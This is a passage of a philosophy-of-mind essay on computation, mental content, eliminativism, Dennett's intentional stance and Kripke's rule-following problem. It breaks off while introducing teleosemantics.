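The mechanistic account is also a response to the worry that everything computes. Putnam's early view was roughly that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states and change in step with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how little this requires with the example of a rock warming up in the morning sun, which on this view carries out the computation of a device that switches back and forth between 0 and 1.

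| Moment | Temperature of the rock | State that the mapping assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | 0 |
| 2 | T + 1 | 1 |
| 3 | T + 2 | 0 |
| 4 | T + 3 | 1 |

Under this mapping the rock goes through the sequence 0101, so by Putnam's early standard it is computing. In 1988 Putnam himself argued that one can map any physical system onto any such automaton over a limited time, and Searle made a similar claim about a wall. Piccinini, for example, matches the successive states of his desk to those of his web browser, which would make the desk run the browser. If mappings are this easy to find, we learn nothing about the brain by saying that it runs a certain program. Putnam concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, because anything that behaved as if it had a certain inner organisation would count as having it.

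Functionalists have responded by restricting which mappings count:

- *Counterfactuals.* The system must also be such that it would have gone through the right states in other circumstances. The rock fails this test, because at temperature T in the evening it would cool down instead of moving on to T + 1.
- *Causes.* Each state must cause the next. The rock's temperature at one moment doesn't cause the rise that follows, because the sun does. David Chalmers adds that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the system.
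- *Information.* Neal Anderson and Piccinini require that a physical state reveal no more and no less about what comes next in the computation than the computational state does. Someone who knows that the rock is at T + 2 knows that this is the second 0 in the sequence, but someone who knows only that the state is 0 does not.

Piccinini also points out that in the desk example the match between desk and browser comes entirely from the mapping, since the browser has to run before someone can pair its states with the desk's. In a real scientific model, a researcher fixes the mapping at the start and then runs the program to find out what the system will do next.

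Under the first two restrictions, almost everything still computes something, since any object has some causal structure. On the mechanistic account, the rock computes nothing, because its parts are not organised to perform functions. None of these restrictions depends on content, so the triviality problem does not show that computation needs representation.

### One gate, two functions

A single electronic gate poses a harder problem. It has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts.

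| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V |

If 5 volts stands for "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, and the gate computes AND. But if 0 volts stands for "true", the output is true whenever at least one input is, and the same gate computes OR. The gate satisfies all the restrictions on mapping under both readings.

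Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, connects a gate of this kind to an arm with pressure sensors on the left and right of its grasping surface. If a high voltage signals pressure, the gate in the table outputs the signal for "pressed" only when there is pressure on both sides, so AND explains how the arm moves. If a low voltage signals pressure, the gate outputs that signal when there is pressure on either side, so OR explains it. The gate is physically the same in both cases, so something outside it must determine which function is relevant. Shagrir argues that the content of the voltages determines this.

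Several mechanists reply that the voltage table is the whole computation, and that "AND" and "OR" are two labels for it. This reply works well for anyone who, like Stich or Schweizer, wants no content at all. Shagrir points out that it is more awkward for Egan, because she counts the mathematical function as part of the theory. If nothing in the theory distinguishes AND from OR, mathematical content is only a gloss too. Egan may not mind much, since she already says there is little point in asking whether a state "really" represents a particular vector.

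Physical states have to be grouped before they can be labelled, which creates another problem. Suppose a gate has two inputs, each at 0 or 10 volts, and its output is their average. Mixed inputs give an output of 5 volts. If 5 volts counts as the same state as 10, the output is high for three of the four input combinations, but if it counts as the same state as 0, the output is high for only one. Relabelling cannot settle whether 5 volts and 10 volts are one state or two. A mechanist can check whether the next component in the circuit responds to both voltages in the same way. Shagrir answers that the same ambiguity can arise for the system as a whole, so some mechanists also appeal to the system's environment.

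### Does computation need a mapmaker?

Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, argue that such choices always depend on an outside interpreter, even on mechanistic accounts. Their main concern is consciousness, but their argument also applies to content. If two physically different systems perform the same computation, then the computation is an abstract type that both belong to. Requiring a suitable mechanism narrows the type but leaves it just as abstract. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that a "mapmaker" must still decide where the system ends, which physical differences count as different states, and which states are inputs and outputs. They accept that natural selection can give a mechanism a function without anyone interpreting it, but deny that selection can settle which computation the mechanism performs, since one evolved mechanism will fit several incompatible computational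 descriptions.

If they are right, the explanation still depends on intentionality, because a mapmaker has purposes and takes one thing to stand for another. Explaining the mind by computation would then presuppose a mind that it had not explained. In Dennett's terms, this would be a loan of intelligence that is never repaid. Egan already faces a milder form of this difficulty, because a gloss needs a theorist whose purposes must themselves be about something.

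The step from abstraction to a mapmaker is weak. "Pump" is also an abstract type, covering both hearts and steel machines, but hearts pumped blood long before anyone grouped them with steel machines. The gate is better evidence for Bishop and Nasuto, though it mostly shows that someone has to choose the labels "true" and "false". A functionalist who defines mental states by the pattern of transitions does not need these labels, any more than the drinks machine needs the name "S1". Bishop and Nasuto also concede that fewer computational descriptions fit a system as it becomes more complex. Their case is strongest for the grouping of states. If the causal relations among a brain's parts, together with its surroundings, always settled which differences between states count, the brain would need no mapmaker. Shagrir's examples suggest that the causal relations inside the brain may not be enough,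 but Bishop and Nasuto have not shown that the surroundings could never settle the rest.

### Content in the psychology of perception

Burge and Michael Rescorla have another objection to content-free explanation. They think successful theories of perception already explain what people see by citing the content of perceptual states, and that philosophers have no good reason to remove that content. Burge relied on David Marr's theory of vision, and Rescorla on newer models that treat perception as estimation under uncertainty.

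The perception of shading is a standard example. People usually see a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom as a bump, and if they turn it upside down they see a dent. Psychologists explain this by saying that the visual system assumes that light comes from above. In a Bayesian model, the probability of a hypothesis *h* given an image *e* follows the rule

p(*h* | *e*) ∝ p(*e* | *h*) × p(*h*)

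Suppose bumps and dents are equally common, and the visual system gives light from above a probability of 0.9 and light from below 0.1. A bump lit from above and a dent lit from below would produce the same image, a disc that is bright at the top. The model therefore gives "bump" a probability of 0.9 when the image is such a disc. It identifies these hypotheses by what they are about, namely shapes and directions of light.

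Schweizer and Egan could replace "bump" with a neutral name, such as "state H", without changing the arithmetic. Egan could then add the ecological fact that light usually comes from above, which explains why H usually occurs when a bump is in view and why it sometimes occurs when a dent lit from below is in view. This explanation covers the same events as the psychologist's, but it does not classify the dent case as a misperception unless someone adds a gloss.

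The question is then whether psychologists set out to explain the occurrence of H or the fact that someone sees a bump. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) argues against Egan that content is a genuine part of the explanation in some areas of cognitive neuroscience, though not necessarily all. A commenter on Egan's summary made the related objection that theorists begin with an ability described in intentional terms, such as catching prey, and need this description to decide which correlations between brain and world are relevant. The intentional description therefore seems to come first rather than being added at the end. Egan agrees that theorists describe what they want to explain in intentional terms, but denies that the explanation must also be intentional.

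Egan is right that an explanation need not use the terms we use to describe what it explains. A chemist can explain why a cake failed to rise without using the concept of a cake. But the chemist's account does show why the cake is flat, whereas an account of state H doesn't show why anyone sees a bump unless something connects the two. Egan gives this task to the gloss, which she describes as "connective tissue" between the causal theory and the ability that it explains. Mazviita Chirimuuta, in *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, objects to the underlying rule that scientific explanations of representation may mention only causal processes. Under that rule, she argues, a theory's failure to account for our ordinary notion of representation is no evidence against that notion, because the rule excluded content in advance.

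## Whether intentional vocabulary can be given up

Egan and Schweizer take content out of the explanation of thinking but still let people describe one another as believers. Eliminativists would give up that description as well. They reject folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining what people do by what they believe and want. They regard it as a theory, so they think it could turn out to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* notes that anyone who denies that some type of thing exists is an eliminativist about it, so Holbach was an eliminativist about free will and Hume arguably one about the self. Eliminativism about beliefs is much younger, and its best-known defenders are the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland.

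Paul Churchland thinks that folk psychology explains little, has barely changed in centuries and does not connect with the other sciences. He expects neuroscience to show that beliefs do not exist, as chemistry showed that there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. But scientists can explain something without denying that it exists, as physicists did when they explained the heat of a gas as the motion of its molecules.

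A functionalist can be an eliminativist. Churchland allows that a thing may be a cognitive system because of its abstract organisation, and denies only that beliefs and desires are among the states of that organisation. He also warns that functional definitions can protect a bad theory. A chemist could have defined "phlogisticated" as whatever state makes a thing able to burn and disappears when it burns, adding that wood and charcoal realise this state differently. Defining belief by its role therefore doesn't show that anyone has beliefs. Lewis's Ramsey sentence is true only if some states fit the roles, and there may be no such states.

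Some opponents reply that anyone who denies that beliefs exist refutes herself. Others reply that a theory without beliefs would leave out patterns that really exist. These arguments are independent, and the second is much stronger.

### The charge of self-refutation

A crude version of the charge, which *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism* (2006) sets out in order to reject it, runs roughly as follows:

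1. The eliminativist sincerely says, "There are no beliefs."
2. Whoever sincerely says something believes it.
3. So the eliminativist believes that there are no beliefs.
4. So there is at least one belief, and eliminativism is false.

An eliminativist will deny step 2. She expects neuroscience to replace the concept of belief with a better one that covers whatever underlies her sincere remarks.

Lynne Rudder Baker's version takes this promise into account. In a chapter of Baker (1987), in *Saving Belief*, called "The threat of cognitive suicide", the argument concerns what the eliminativist is doing when she argues for her view. One strand of it goes like this:

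1. The eliminativist offers evidence and asks us to accept her thesis because of it.
2. To accept a thesis because of evidence is to be in a state with content, since one has to accept that thesis and not some other.
3. If the thesis is true, nobody is ever in a state with content.
4. So if the thesis is true, nobody can rationally accept it.

Baker argues similarly about assertion. A parrot could make the sounds "There are no beliefs" without claiming anything, and a philosopher seems to differ from the parrot because she means something by them. Neither argument shows that eliminativism is false. A thesis might be true even if nobody could accept it for good reasons, just as it might one day be true that nobody is alive, though nobody could then say so.

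Paul Boghossian's version, from 1990, concerns truth itself, so it threatens more:

1. The usual arguments against content in the mind apply equally to sentences. If they succeed, no sentence has content either.
2. A sentence is true or false only if it has a truth condition, which is what would have to be the case for it to be true. It has a truth condition only if it has content.
3. So if eliminativism is right, no sentence is true or false.
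4. But the eliminativist says that "Mary believes that it is raining" is false and that her own thesis is true.

Someone who rejects mental content could fall back on saying that "Mary believes that it is raining" is neither true nor false because, like "Hooray!", it doesn't state a fact. Boghossian answers that she would then need to distinguish sentences that state facts from sentences that don't. That distinction depends on a substantial notion of truth, which she has given up along with content.

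### Vital spirit

The Churchlands reply that such arguments beg the question, which Patricia Churchland illustrated with a parody. In the seventeenth century, many people thought that living things differ from dead ones by containing a vital spirit. They could have told anyone who denied this that if there is no vital spirit, he has none and is therefore dead, so his words are meaningless and nobody need take his denial seriously.

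The vitalist's refutation fails because it relies on the vitalist's own account of what it is to be alive. Paul Churchland makes the same logical point. Boghossian and Baker derive an absurdity from eliminativism together with a theory on which meaning, acceptance or truth requires states with content. The absurdity shows that at least one of these is false, but it doesn't show which. An eliminativist who has independent reasons to distrust folk psychology will reject the theory.

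This is correct but incomplete, and the parody makes the eliminativist's position look easier to defend than it is. Biologists could eventually explain the difference between a live dog and a dead one by breathing, circulation and metabolism. But an eliminativist who gives up "assert" and "true" without replacing them cannot say what she is doing when she publishes a paper, or why a reader should prefer her conclusion to its opposite. She has used words that her theory does not yet entitle her to use, though she has not contradicted herself. Lycan, an American philosopher who defends folk psychology, thinks introspection and the indispensability of beliefs can each yield a powerful defence of it, and he does not rest his own case on the charge of "cognitive suicide".

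### Replacing "assert" and "true"

Baker set out what a successor to "assert" would have to do. Without appealing to the content of mental states, it would have to:

- distinguish an assertion from other noises that people make;
- distinguish asserting one thing from asserting another;
- leave room for the difference between speaking sincerely and lying.

Paul Churchland has suggested that brains represent the world somewhat as maps do. A street map of San Diego can be more or less accurate, although no part of it resembles a sentence. A commenter on *The Self-Refutation Argument Against Eliminativism*, who had studied the leech's nervous system for his doctorate, gives the example of leeches, which have internal maps of where something has touched their bodies and use them to guide their movements. We can call such a map accurate without crediting the leech with beliefs. On this view, a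 liar has an accurate inner map and says something that conflicts with it.

The post's author replies with a dilemma. If the inner states settle which claim a person is making, they amount to beliefs, whether or not they look like sentences. If they don't, they cannot satisfy Baker's second demand. The first half of the dilemma is persuasive to anyone who defines belief loosely, as Dennett does. It is less persuasive against Churchland, who could reply that the inner states are so unlike what folk psychology describes that "belief" is a misleading name for them. He once imagined a future language whose strings people would judge by virtues we cannot yet describe, rather than as true or false.

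Parent (2022), in the draft paper *Eliminativism and Reading One's Own Mind*, is agnostic about eliminativism but wants a way of stating it that does not presuppose content. On Parent's definition, someone *upholds* p if and only if she is disposed to utter "p" under Normal conditions. Parent takes the idea of Normal conditions from the philosopher Ruth Millikan. They are the conditions that explain why speakers keep using the sentence, not the most common ones. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but animals go on producing sperm because some do. Similarly, English speakers go on saying "A cat is on the mat" because hearers can use the utterance to find out about a cat, much as they use a thermometer to find out the temperature. To affirm the sentence is to utter it under Normal conditions, which makes it available for inferences that depend only on the shapes of sentences.

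Parent treats "true" even more simply. Affirming that "snow is white" is true amounts, computationally, to affirming "snow is white". This is a deflationary account of truth, meaning that it leaves nothing further to explain about what makes a sentence true. It lets the eliminativist resist Boghossian's second step. When she calls "Mary believes that it is raining" false, she is only saying that Mary does not believe that it is raining, which requires no truth conditions.

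These substitutes meet some of Baker's demands. They distinguish an assertion from a cough, because a cough plays no part in inference. A shopkeeper who tells a burglar "The safe is empty" but goes on guarding it has uttered a sentence that he does not use in his own inferences, which is a fair description of a lie. Distinguishing one assertion from another is harder. An Englishwoman who says "It's raining" and a German who says "Es regnet" assert the same thing, but Parent's definition identifies only the sentence each of them upholds. To match the two sentences without mentioning meaning, one would have to compare their roles in inference and in response to the weather. Boghossian could add that the deflationary account works only for sentences that one understands, and that understanding looks like another state with content.

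The charge of self-refutation thus shows that eliminativists still have to replace the intentional vocabulary they use, not that their theory is incoherent. Parent has done part of this work. Much remains, because they must replace "understands" and "evidence" as well as "asserts" and "true", but no argument here shows that it cannot be done.

### Bakker on a brain that cannot see itself

R. Scott Bakker thinks intentional vocabulary seems impossible to give up only because of how our brains are built. *From Scripture to Fantasy* (Bakker 2017) starts from a finding reported by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. When patients look back on a painful medical procedure, their ratings of the total pain follow the average of the pain at its worst and the pain at the end, and the procedure's length has no effect. That may be why people tend to peel off a bandage slowly, which hurts less at any moment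 but for longer. Memory drops the information about duration, and people don't notice that anything is missing.

Bakker believes that all our knowledge of our own minds is like this. A brain is too complicated to keep track of its own workings, so evolution gave it shortcuts that solve particular practical problems using very little information. For example, saying "She thinks the shop is shut" lets us predict where she will go without mentioning her neurons. Philosophers then apply these shortcuts to a different problem, that of what a belief really is. Since the shortcuts give no sign of what they leave out, philosophical reflection is "blind to its own blindness". *Discontinuity Thesis* applies the same idea to the impression that meaning stands outside the natural order. If the brain has no information about the causes of its own states, those states will seem to have no ordinary causes.

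Bakker can answer the charge of self-refutation and still use the word "believes", just as an astronomer can talk about the sunrise. Using a shortcut does not commit anyone to a philosopher's theory of it. This reply works against the crude version of the charge but is less effective against Baker's version, because Bakker also calls some claims mistaken and some methods reliable, and he needs to explain what those words mean for a mechanism.

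His diagnosis would explain why eliminativism seems absurd even if it is true, but it does not show that eliminativism is true. We know that patients neglect duration because we can compare their reports with a clock, but nobody has a comparable check on whether people have beliefs. Parent draws a more cautious conclusion from similar considerations. Evolution may have made introspection reliable about where something hurts, but there is no such reason to expect it to be reliable about whether beliefs exist. This weakens the argument from introspection without settling the question.

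Bakker also needs to explain why shortcuts that use so little information work so well. They could hardly do so unless they responded to something real.

### The emergency call

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn describes a pedestrian who sees a car skid and hit a pole. The pedestrian looks into the car, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows the American emergency number can guess that he will dial another 1.

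A physicist could in principle reach the same prediction from the light entering the man's eyes and the state of his nerves and muscles. But the man might instead have heard the crash, smelled smoke or read a note from a child, and he might have dialled with his left hand or with a pencil. These cases share no physical property that would explain why they all end in the same call. In each case, though, he believes someone is hurt, wants to get help and knows which number to ring. Pylyshyn concludes that a theory without such terms would need a separate explanation for every case and would miss the generalisation that covers them all.

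Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, adapts an objection from Robert Nozick and imagines Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do from the motions of particles. One of them watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predicts every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But the market would have gone on the same way if the broker had pressed the keys differently or another broker had made the call. A Martian who doesn't see this has missed a real pattern, like someone who knows the exact shape of one spark plug but doesn't know that a different device could do its job.

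Dennett then has a Martian and a human compete to predict the same events. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen, ask the caller whether he is bringing the boss to dinner, and tell him to buy some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision, and the human's success looks like magic to him.

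Both examples show that a purely physical vocabulary would lose something, but not yet that a purely functional one would. Computational descriptions also ignore the difference between a left hand and a right one, and Stich would say that every version of the pedestrian stores a symbol of the same type, which leads to the call. Refuting him requires people who share a belief but not a computational state, and such people are easy to imagine. A Spanish speaker and an English speaker, or a blind witness and a sighted one, might store and process the news of an accident very differently and both ring for help. If their inner organisation differs at every level a psychologist would describe, only intentional terms capture what they have in common. But if it is the same at some more abstract level, Stich can describe what they share at that level. The argument from lost patterns therefore depends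 partly on how similar people's inner organisation turns out to be.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett turns the idea into a condition, proposing that intentional terms are legitimate only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. A simple thermostat fails this test because one mechanism explains everything it does. The man at the telephone passes, at least relative to the vocabulary of physics.

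### A picture with 900 dots

Dennett later gave a general account of what makes a pattern real. His example is an image made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the image shows five black squares separated by white gaps. Sending the image dot by dot takes 900 bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Sending the rule is much quicker. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

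Now suppose someone flips each dot from black to white, or from white to black, with probability *p*. To transmit the result exactly, one can send the rule and then say which dots break it. With the best possible code, the exceptions take on average

900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

At 1 per cent, for example, about nine dots are wrong. Specifying one dot's position among 900 takes almost ten bits, so nine positions would take about 88. A good code needs only about 73, mainly because the order of the list doesn't matter.

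| Chance that a dot is flipped | Bits for the exceptions | Bits saved, before adding the short rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

At 25 per cent the squares are hard to make out, but the rule still saves 170 bits, minus the few bits needed to state it. At 50 per cent each dot is as likely to be black as white, whatever colour it was before, so the rule saves nothing and no pattern is left. Geometry Matters reports a similar result with real files. Six checkerboard images with increasing noise, each 65 KB before compression, were compressed to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB.

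For a person, the dots are everything she does, and the rule is a description of her beliefs and desires together with the assumption that she acts sensibly on them. Her slips and lapses are the flipped dots. She forgets things and changes her mind, so the description will have many exceptions, but it may still be far shorter than a full record of her movements. Dennett accepts that two observers might describe a noisy image by different rules, each with its own exceptions, and save equally many bits. He holds that both patterns would then be real, and that there would be no further fact about which was right.

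One weakness of the test is that the length of a description depends on the language. If a language had a one-letter word for a particular random image, that image would be very easy to transmit. The usual remedy is to count the bits needed to explain the language to the receiver, but for an image of only 900 dots these can outnumber the bits saved. The result also depends on what one wants to reproduce. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* points out that randomness is highly compressible if the aim is to produce more data of the same kind and not one particular sample. For example, tossing a coin 900 times is enough to produce another image like the one at 50 per cent.

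*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) objects to the step from patterns to models. Dennett regards a high-level model, such as a description of someone's beliefs, as a compressed version of the detailed behaviour it is about. The article argues that how data scientists actually work complicates this picture and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. At least in the case of belief, there is a visible gap between a model and a compressed record. "She wants to catch the 8.15" predicts that a woman will be at the station but almost nothing about where she will put her feet, so nobody could reconstruct the detailed record from it. It is useful because we seldom care where she puts her feet, so its usefulness depends on our interests as well as on her.

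### Realist or instrumentalist

Philosophers have disagreed about whether Dennett thinks people really have beliefs. An instrumentalist holds that talk of beliefs is useful for prediction and need not be true. A textbook chapter, *The Intentional Stance*, goes further and presents Dennett as an eliminativist who thinks we would lose nothing by supposing that neither machines nor people have real intentionality.

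*True Believers* does not fit that reading. Dennett writes there that belief is a "perfectly objective phenomenon", though one that can be seen only by someone who uses the intentional strategy. He counts anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively as a believer in the fullest sense. He rejects both the idea that having a belief is like having a virus, which a doctor could find by looking inside, and the idea that it is like having style, which depends on who is judging.

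The definition risks counting too many things as believers. If we say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it will not move. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. Thermostats are a more serious case, and he treats them as the lowest point on a scale. A simple thermostat's "belief" is about a boiler only because someone connected it to a boiler. If it were connected to a water tank, the same state would be about the water level. Suppose engineers give it an eye that can spot shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. The more they add, the fewer other jobs the device could do without extensive internal changes. Eventually there is, in practice, only one sensible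 account of what its states are about.

This view is realist about patterns but not about separate inner sentences. Its drawback, which Dennett accepts, is that there may be no fact about exactly what someone believes when he deceives himself or seems to believe contradictory things. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, similarly held in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that intentional concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, and that it is therefore a mistake to demand a definition that settles every conceivable case.

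In *Instrumental Intentionality*, Baker argues that Dennett offers physicalists a third option besides showing that beliefs are scientifically respectable or admitting that every statement about them is false. She thinks this option fails because Dennett's official theory conflicts with how he uses its key concepts. The charge is fair if he both treats the stance as a mere convenience and relies on beliefs to explain what people do. It has less force against the view in *True Believers*, because a pattern can be real and explain things without being a separate object in the head. For example, a traffic jam explains why a driver is late, although it consists only of the positions and movements of cars.

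### Who interprets the interpreter?

On Dennett's account, people have beliefs because someone can usefully take the intentional stance toward them. This seems to lead to a regress. Taking the stance toward a woman involves having beliefs about her, and on this account the interpreter has those beliefs because someone could take the stance toward him, and so on.

Dennett can stop the regress of actual interpreters. He says that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but that whether it would succeed is an objective matter. A castaway whom nobody ever observes has beliefs because someone who adopted the stance would be able to predict what she does. In the same way, the image with 1 per cent noise has a pattern even if nobody looks at it.

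Dennett's definition of a believer is still circular, because the strategy it refers to consists of treating something as if it had beliefs. To avoid mentioning belief, he would have to describe the strategy as a procedure that takes in facts about a creature's surroundings, history and needs and produces predictions. This is easy in a very narrow domain such as chess, where a program can calculate its opponent's best reply without anyone having to interpret the program. If such a procedure existed for people in general, "believer" could mean anything whose behaviour the procedure predicts well, and the definition would not mention an interpreter.

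Dennett draws a different lesson from the Martians. A Martian who bets with a human already treats that human as someone who wants to win. And if the Martians observe, theorise and communicate, Dennett says, they must see themselves as intentional systems too, even if they never see us that way. This resembles Baker's argument, and an eliminativist would give the same reply by asking why only a believer can theorise. Dennett has shown only that we cannot at present take part in a discussion without treating one another as believers.

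### The "ought" in the strategy

A general procedure of this kind would have to state what Dennett leaves to the interpreter's judgement. His basic rule is to credit a system with the beliefs, and then the desires, that it *ought* to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. In practice, the interpreter attributes belief in every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. False beliefs need a special explanation. If a man in a bar believes there is a snake on the next stool, the explanation might begin with a hallucination, but it also includes many true beliefs, such as that he is in a bar and that the stool is next to him.

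The rule appears to bring norms back into a theory that began with prediction. Paul Churchland thinks that the appearance is misleading. He compares two laws:

- If someone believes that p, and believes that if p then q, then, barring confusion or distraction, she believes that q.
- If a gas has pressure *P*, volume *V* and quantity *μ*, then, barring very high pressure or density, its temperature is *PV*/*μR*, where *R* is a constant.

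The gas law relies on relations between numbers, and nobody thinks this makes it a rule about how gases ought to behave. The law about belief relies on relations between propositions, which are just as objective. Churchland says norms are involved only because we happen to value reasoning of this kind.

But people treat exceptions to the two laws differently. If a gas departs from the gas law, physicists conclude the law holds only approximately. If a man believes it is raining and that rain makes the road slippery, and still drives as if the road were dry, we say that *he* has gone wrong. Dennett could use compression to find the shortest description of the man's behaviour without using the word "ought". But suppose most gamblers expect red after a long run of black, although earlier spins do not affect the next one. The shortest description of gamblers will then include this expectation,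 so it will no longer count as an exception. If Dennett chooses the rule by its length, he avoids norms but cannot distinguish a common mistake from a correct habit. He can preserve that distinction by keeping the ideal of rationality, but the ideal does not come from the record of behaviour.

### The stance as mathematics

One way to make the stance precise is to replace "rational" with "optimal". *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) does this for systems that receive inputs and give possibly random outputs in discrete steps. It describes a system only by its policy π, which gives the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs, and not by its internal workings.

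An observer then imagines an environment, ε, for the system. It takes the system's outputs, sends back signals that the system can sense, and at every step also registers either success or lack of success. The system may be unable to detect success. Its supposed goal is that success should occur at least once. The observer may attribute ε to the system if no other policy would do better there, that is, if for every policy π′

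P(at least one success | π, ε) ≥ P(at least one success | π′, ε).

The environment ε stands for both what the system "believes" about its surroundings and what it "wants". It need not resemble the system's actual surroundings.

Every system behaves optimally in some environment, because all policies are equally good where success is impossible. For each deterministic system, there is also an environment in which its behaviour is the *only* optimal one. For example, we can credit Block's drinks machine with the belief that departing from its table even once would make success impossible for ever, so its only rational course is to do exactly what the table says. A system that behaves randomly can never be uniquely optimal, because its behaviour is a mixture of deterministic policies that would do just as well.

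The framework also describes how attributed beliefs change. Suppose that on its first step a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters room X, and otherwise fails and enters room Y. It cannot tell the rooms apart. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring a first. The system needs only one success, so it should always choose B, as if it were certain of being in Y, even though the evidence suggests that it is probably in X. McGregor and colleagues call the matching rule for updating beliefs "value-laden filtering", in which the system takes account of what it has sensed and also assumes that it has not yet succeeded. An observer can recover ordinary updating by redescribing the environment so that success happens at most once, so the beliefs one attributes depend on how one describes the goal.

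Even this kind of updating does not fit some systems with limited memory. In a standard puzzle, an absent-minded driver has to take the second exit but cannot remember whether he has already passed the first. His best policy is to turn off with a certain probability at each exit, and no attribution that updates in the value-laden way fits this policy.

The mathematics replaces Dennett's "ought" with a maximum, so it needs no norm, but as a result the intentional stance can be applied to everything. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework identifies which attributions are consistent with what a system does, but not which of them are better or more natural. It also cannot separate beliefs that describe the same state of the world. Someone may believe that there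 are seven biscuits in a jar without believing that the square of their number is 49, but the framework treats these as one belief. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on a system's memory and reasoning would help to pick out the more useful attributions, but they have only begun to study such limits.

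## How a mechanism can be right or wrong

A causal description of a single machine covers what the machine does and what it would do in other circumstances, but not what it should do. Similarly, nobody could tell from a record of gamblers' behavior that those who expect red after a long run of black are mistaken.

Correctness is therefore harder to fit into a causal description than feeling or reasoning. Feeling a pain and drawing a conclusion both happen at particular times, so a scientist can at least look for their causes. But the correctness of an answer is a relation rather than an event. It holds between the answer the system gave and the one it should have given, which may never have occurred anywhere.

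### Plus and quus

The best-known argument on this point comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has done many sums, but never one containing a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she should answer 5. He suggests that until now she has meant *quus* by it:

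x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about her makes it true that she meant plus.

She might reply that she learned a general method for adding two numbers: she counts out two heaps of marbles, pushes them together and counts the result. But she has also applied "count" to only a limited number of heaps. Perhaps she meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that a heap made by joining two others gets the answer 5 if either of them had 57 marbles or more. The sceptic can reinterpret any further rule she cites in the same way.

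We also can't answer the sceptic by pointing out that plus is simpler than quus. Simplicity is a reason to choose one hypothesis over another when there is some fact for them to be about, and the sceptic doubts that there is one.

### Why dispositions do not decide

A functionalist will probably say that the woman meant plus because, even before anyone asked, she was disposed to answer 125. Functional definitions already rely on such facts about what would have happened. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite, while addition covers every pair of numbers. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. Her dispositions therefore fit both plus and a function that matches plus for all the numbers she could handle and gives 5 for the rest.

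One could ask instead what she would answer with unlimited time and memory. Kripke replied that nobody knows what a person with such an enormous brain would do, and that we cannot stipulate that she would go on adding. Fodor thought this unfair, because scientists idealise all the time. Nobody knows in detail what would happen if molecules met the conditions of the ideal gas law, but physicists rely on the law anyway.

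Fodor's reply to the problem of finiteness is reasonable, but people also make mistakes. Suppose the woman regularly forgets to carry, so that she is disposed to answer 115. If her dispositions determine what she means, she is correctly computing an unusual function that ignores carrying. To avoid this result, the functionalist must set aside the dispositions that are errors, but identifying them requires already knowing which function the woman meant.

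The same problem arises for the calculator with a loose connection. Its physical behaviour alone does not show whether it is a faulty adding machine or a working machine that computes some other function. Kripke's solution appeals to the community of speakers who check one another's answers, but many philosophers have looked for a standard of correctness in nature instead.

### The horse that was a cow

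Fodor discussed a related difficulty with causal theories of content in *Psychosemantics* (1987). The simplest such theory holds that an inner symbol is about whatever causes it. If horses cause a certain symbol in someone's head, the symbol means "horse". But on a dark night a cow may cause it too, and we want to say that the person has mistaken the cow for a horse. On the simple theory, though, the symbol then means "horse or cow on a dark night", so the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the cause of any apparent error can be added to the symbol's meaning with an "or".

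The theory could say that a symbol means only what causes it under good conditions, such as daylight. But the theorist has to define good conditions without assuming what the symbol means, which rules out defining them as the conditions in which people recognise horses correctly. Fodor proposed that cows cause the symbol only because horses do, and not the other way round. If horses had no tendency to cause it, nobody would mistake a cow for a horse. This proposal correctly implies that the symbol means "horse", but critics have asked what could make the dependence run in this direction, other than the fact that the symbol means "horse".

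### What a mechanism was selected to do

Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander take their standard of correctness from biology. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the noise contributed nothing. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, even in a heart too weak to do it. Philosophers call the extension of this idea to meaning *teleosemantics*, and its general form is as follows:

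1. Earlier versions of a mechanism had a certain effect.
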